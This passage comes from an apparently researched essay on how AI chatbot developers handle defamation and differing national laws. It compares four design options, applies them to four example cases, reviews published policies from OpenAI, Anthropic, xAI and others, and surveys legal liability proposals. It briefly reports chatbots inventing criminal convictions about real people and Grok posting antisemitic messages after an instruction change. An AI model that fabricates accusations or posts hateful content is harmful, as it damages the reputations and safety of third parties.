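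This design confines each country's restrictions to users in that country. But a user's location is often uncertain, and other factors also determine which law applies. Following local law can also make answers worse. A model designed only to satisfy American law might not mention that the bribery accusation against M, the minister, is unproven. Testing would also take a lot of work. If each version needs the 30,000 test questions calculated earlier, 50 countries would require 1.5 million, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

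A developer could also handle accuracy and local law separately. It would train one model to check identities and sources and to meet the same confidence thresholds everywhere. A separate program would then compare each answer with a list of legal limits before the user sees it. Each entry on the list would give the country, the forbidden statement, the law or court order behind it, and a review date. If South Korea stopped punishing true statements online, the developer could delete an entry instead of retraining the model.

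The filter would make mistakes, especially with unfamiliar legal ideas. Even the best system failed most of the SafePyramid cases that used them. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the filter out. Governments may also make more demands if they know a company can hide a sentence within hours.

The fourth design has the same accuracy standard but no list. The developer waits for a legal order, confirms it is genuine, appeals if there are good grounds, and complies only with whatever restrictions it can't overturn. This forces a government to justify each restriction. It also keeps the developer from guessing what the law forbids, which often leads companies to remove too much.

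Contesting orders can be slow and costly. Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia in April 2017 after the site kept articles that the government wanted removed. The country's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2019 that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the next month, almost three years after the block began. Twitter lost its challenge to Indian blocking orders in 2023, and the court ordered it to pay 5 million rupees. A developer with staff in the country also has to consider their safety. A developer that loses needs a filter anyway, so the main difference from the previous design is that it withholds a statement after being ordered to rather than before.

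### The same four cases

The table applies each design to four cases. The first two are the invented fraud conviction of A, the accountant, and the unproven accusation against M. In the third, a curious neighbour asks about a real theft conviction from 30 years ago. The fourth concerns R, a president whose relatives won public contracts without competition. Court records and newspapers document this, but R's country punishes anyone who publishes it.

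| Case | Strictest rule everywhere | Law of the user's location | Common accuracy standard, local limits in a filter | Accuracy standard alone, orders contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's invented conviction | Left out | Left out where the law is strict; less care where claimants must prove fault | Left out | Left out |
| The accusation against M | Probably never mentioned | Might appear as fact in the US; reported cautiously or left out in England | Reported as unproven, unless local law forbids even that | Reported as unproven |
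| The real theft | Left out, even for someone with a good reason to ask | Stated in the US; probably left out in South Korea and Japan | Stated, except where the law forbids it | Stated until a court orders otherwise |
| R's relatives | Left out everywhere | Left out in R's country, stated elsewhere | Withheld in R's country with a notice, stated elsewhere | Stated everywhere until the developer loses in court or R blocks the service |

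For A and M, a common accuracy standard gives the best answers, and anything a developer adds to it makes little difference. The standard protects A in countries where A could never afford to sue, and it lets voters everywhere learn that people have accused M. The other two cases need more than accuracy.

### What does a developer owe the person described?

A has not agreed to the chatbot's terms, can't see the conversation and has no chance to reply. If the chatbot falsely says that A was convicted of a crime, A can lose a client in Ohio just as in Leeds. Countries disagree about who should prove what and whether carelessness matters, but whether A has been wronged doesn't depend on those rules, because they only determine when a court should make somebody pay.

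In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court protected some false statements, which it recognized could do harm, because punishing them would also silence true ones. If a developer can train its model to avoid false accusations without losing true ones, the Court's reason for tolerating the error no longer applies, even though the legal protection still does. Fairness to the person accused is then a sufficient reason to do the training.

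Fairness also helps decide whether to mention the old theft, because the balance of harm and benefit is the same in Tokyo as in Texas. Under a common standard, the model could therefore leave out private people's old, minor offences unless the question gives a good reason to mention them. That would satisfy most of the laws that protect such people, without the model having to know which one applies.

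One objection is that the company would be writing its own privacy law. An American user has a constitutional right to publish the conviction, and no legislature has asked the model to withhold it. The court file and the newspaper archive remain available, which weakens the objection, but it becomes stronger as more people rely on chatbots to find such records. A politician could also exploit a standard as vague as fairness, so the rule should cover only private people and matters with no bearing on a public role, which would exclude M and R.

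### When should local law prevail?

The main argument for following local law is that people can reasonably disagree about how to balance reputation and speech. South Koreans are arguing in court and in parliament about whether defaming someone with true statements should remain a crime. A California company that ignored the offence would take that decision away from them, and they can't vote the company out. The same argument supports German protection for people who have served their sentences, though an American court would probably strike down a similar rule.

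But under this argument, South Korean voters get a say over what people read in South Korea, not in Chile, so the argument counts against following the strictest rule everywhere. It also never requires a developer to be less accurate. A law that permits a statement doesn't require anyone to make it, so a model that calls the accusation against M unproven doesn't override any American voter's choice.

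Following a local defamation law is hardest to defend when the law hides the conduct of the people who made it. Voters can't judge politicians if they can't find out what they did, so the law weakens the democratic process that is supposed to justify obeying it. A developer could ask whether an elected legislature passed a law and whether people can safely campaign against it. It should ask this about each law instead of ranking countries. India's voters regularly remove governments, yet its ministers can have public prosecutors pursue their critics for defamation. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to UNESCO figures cited by the Oversight Board, so a developer that refused to defer to any country with such a law would rule out most of the world.

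For R, a developer could contest the law and, if it loses, withhold the report only from users in R's country and tell them it is doing so. It could also leave the country to avoid taking part in the censorship, but users there would lose everything else the model could tell them. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to open chatbots that run on their own devices, so they might still get information if the developer left. A small developer with no staff or assets in the country might reasonably ignore the law.

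The company's staff should decide whether a model follows one policy everywhere or adapts to each country, because they can explain the decision and appeal against an order. A model that privately judged which laws to obey would be unpredictable, and nobody could hold it to account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own.

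### What have developers published?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, comes closest to a common standard with local limits. It gives damaging inaccuracies about a person as an example of an error that models should guard against, partly by expressing uncertainty. Models must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Local versions should also comply with local law. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

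OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". The document does not mention defamation, but it requires the model to tell the user what type of information it has left out, and why, in any response where the law requires an omission.

Such a notice would work well for R. A user who reads that local law prevents the model from discussing the president's family at least learns there is something to look for. The same notice would be harmful in the theft case, because "I can't discuss this person's convictions under local law" reveals that there is one. The notice is compulsory only for omissions that go beyond OpenAI's own rules, so OpenAI might avoid this problem by treating an old conviction as private information under those rules. Another solution is to show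 the same general notice with every answer about a named person.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification applies directly to questions such as "How long was A's sentence for fraud?", which assumes that A was convicted.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. It asks its model, Claude, to be open about how confident it is and to weigh values such as privacy, access to information and the rule of law. Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude to read. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a scholar of international law, objects that its design underplays the effects on individuals. His objection is to the whole document, but it applies well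 to defamation, where the person at risk is neither the model nor its user. However, the document's intended reader is weak evidence of how it treats everyone else, and Anthropic does ask Claude to consider harm to third parties.

Other published rules mostly concern what users do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for defamation, and Meta's policy for its Llama models bans creating defamatory content. Someone who asks an innocent question and gets an answer that invents a crime has broken neither rule. The Oversight Board found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all tell users to obey local law. That instruction doesn't cover what the model should do when local law punishes a true statement.

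Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. An invented fraud conviction could do financial harm, but a false story that damaged only someone's friendships would be less clearly covered. Microsoft's 2023 terms for Bing's chatbot said the service was for entertainment. That disclaimer sets no standard for what the model should say.

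xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025 they told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as these were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages, and xAI deleted the line. An instruction to be accurate evidently does not make a model accurate, so a published policy is useful mainly as something to test the model against.

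The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests, including requests that affect training. Outsiders often can't tell whether a government demanded a restriction or a model picked it up by accident, and this disclosure would help them do so.

### What should the law ask of developers?

Developers will also choose policies based on what they can be sued for. In 2023 the *Journal of Free Speech Law* published several articles on liability for AI speech, and each article's approach would encourage somewhat different behaviour.

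Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* combined two rules, which he restates in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. Under the first, a company could be liable even to a public figure if it learns that its software regularly produces a specific falsehood and does not promptly take reasonable steps to stop it. Under the second, a private person could recover proven losses caused by negligent design. One precaution he gives as an example is checking that quotations in an answer exist, which could have caught the invented *Washington Post* article about Jonathan Turley.

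The rule about complaints encourages companies to respond to complaints and fix specific errors, but it doesn't help people who never learn of the errors about them. Suppose a model falsely accuses 1,000 private people in a year, and 20 of them find out and complain. The rule gives the developer a reason to help those 20. A safeguard that prevented 60% of false accusations would spare 600 people, but only a rule about negligence or design gives the developer a legal reason to pay for it. Complaints can also lead a company to block names, unless courts treat a crude block as an unreasonable response.

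American courts have partly tested both ideas. The judges in *Starbuck* and *Keene* have not yet decided whether Google responded reasonably to complaints, and the court in *Walters* left open the possibility that a claimant with technical evidence could prove negligent design.

Nina Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* proposed treating a chatbot as a product. A claimant would argue that its design was defective because a safer one was feasible, much as the buyer of a dangerous car might. The dispute would then focus on the developer's tests and design choices, where the useful evidence is. This would encourage developers to adopt safeguards that competitors have already shown to work before anybody complains.

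The main difficulty is that product liability developed to compensate for injuries and damaged property, not lost reputations. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software sold from December 9, 2026, keep much of that limit. They cover medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after reading an invented murder story might have a claim, but A's lost client would not count. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies in May 2025 over defects in its app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it, which would include a false accusation. M also could not avoid the actual malice rule by calling the claim something else. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a preacher who sued over a parody for emotional distress.

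Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* focuses on the preliminary question of when a company owes anyone a duty to be careful about what its AI tells people. Courts have often said that authors and publishers owe no such duty. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. Professionals who advise a client do have a duty to be careful. If courts followed that distinction, a company selling an AI tool for checking job applicants would need to be more careful than one offering a general chatbot. That would be sensible, though many people use general chatbots to check applicants too. Defamation law already protects third parties from careless falsehoods, so proving a duty is less of an obstacle for someone an AI defames than for someone who follows its bad advice.

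*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, argued that liability will depend on technical details, and that courts should consider which designs their rulings encourage. If Section 230 protected models that copied a web page but not those that composed a summary, developers would have a reason to make models copy. Models would then invent fewer crimes about A, but A would have no claim against the developer when the copied page was wrong. Similarly, a rule that punished companies for what their own tests revealed could discourage testing. Google's loss in Munich and win in Berlin support the article's general point, since only the Munich summary went beyond its sources, though the two courts applied different laws.

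All of these proposals adapt existing law, as Gregory Dickinson recommends in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that detailed rules go out of date, and that the largest companies tend to shape such rules to suit themselves. A statute passed in 2023 might well have required a disclaimer on every answer and excused any company that displayed one.

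His argument for leaving the work to courts is weaker where claims are small. Judges can develop the law only through cases that people bring, and most people in A's position will never sue. The main American claimants so far have been a company and three men with public profiles. A modest statute could help without prescribing any technology, for instance by requiring developers to accept complaints from anyone and disclose how many users received a particular false answer.
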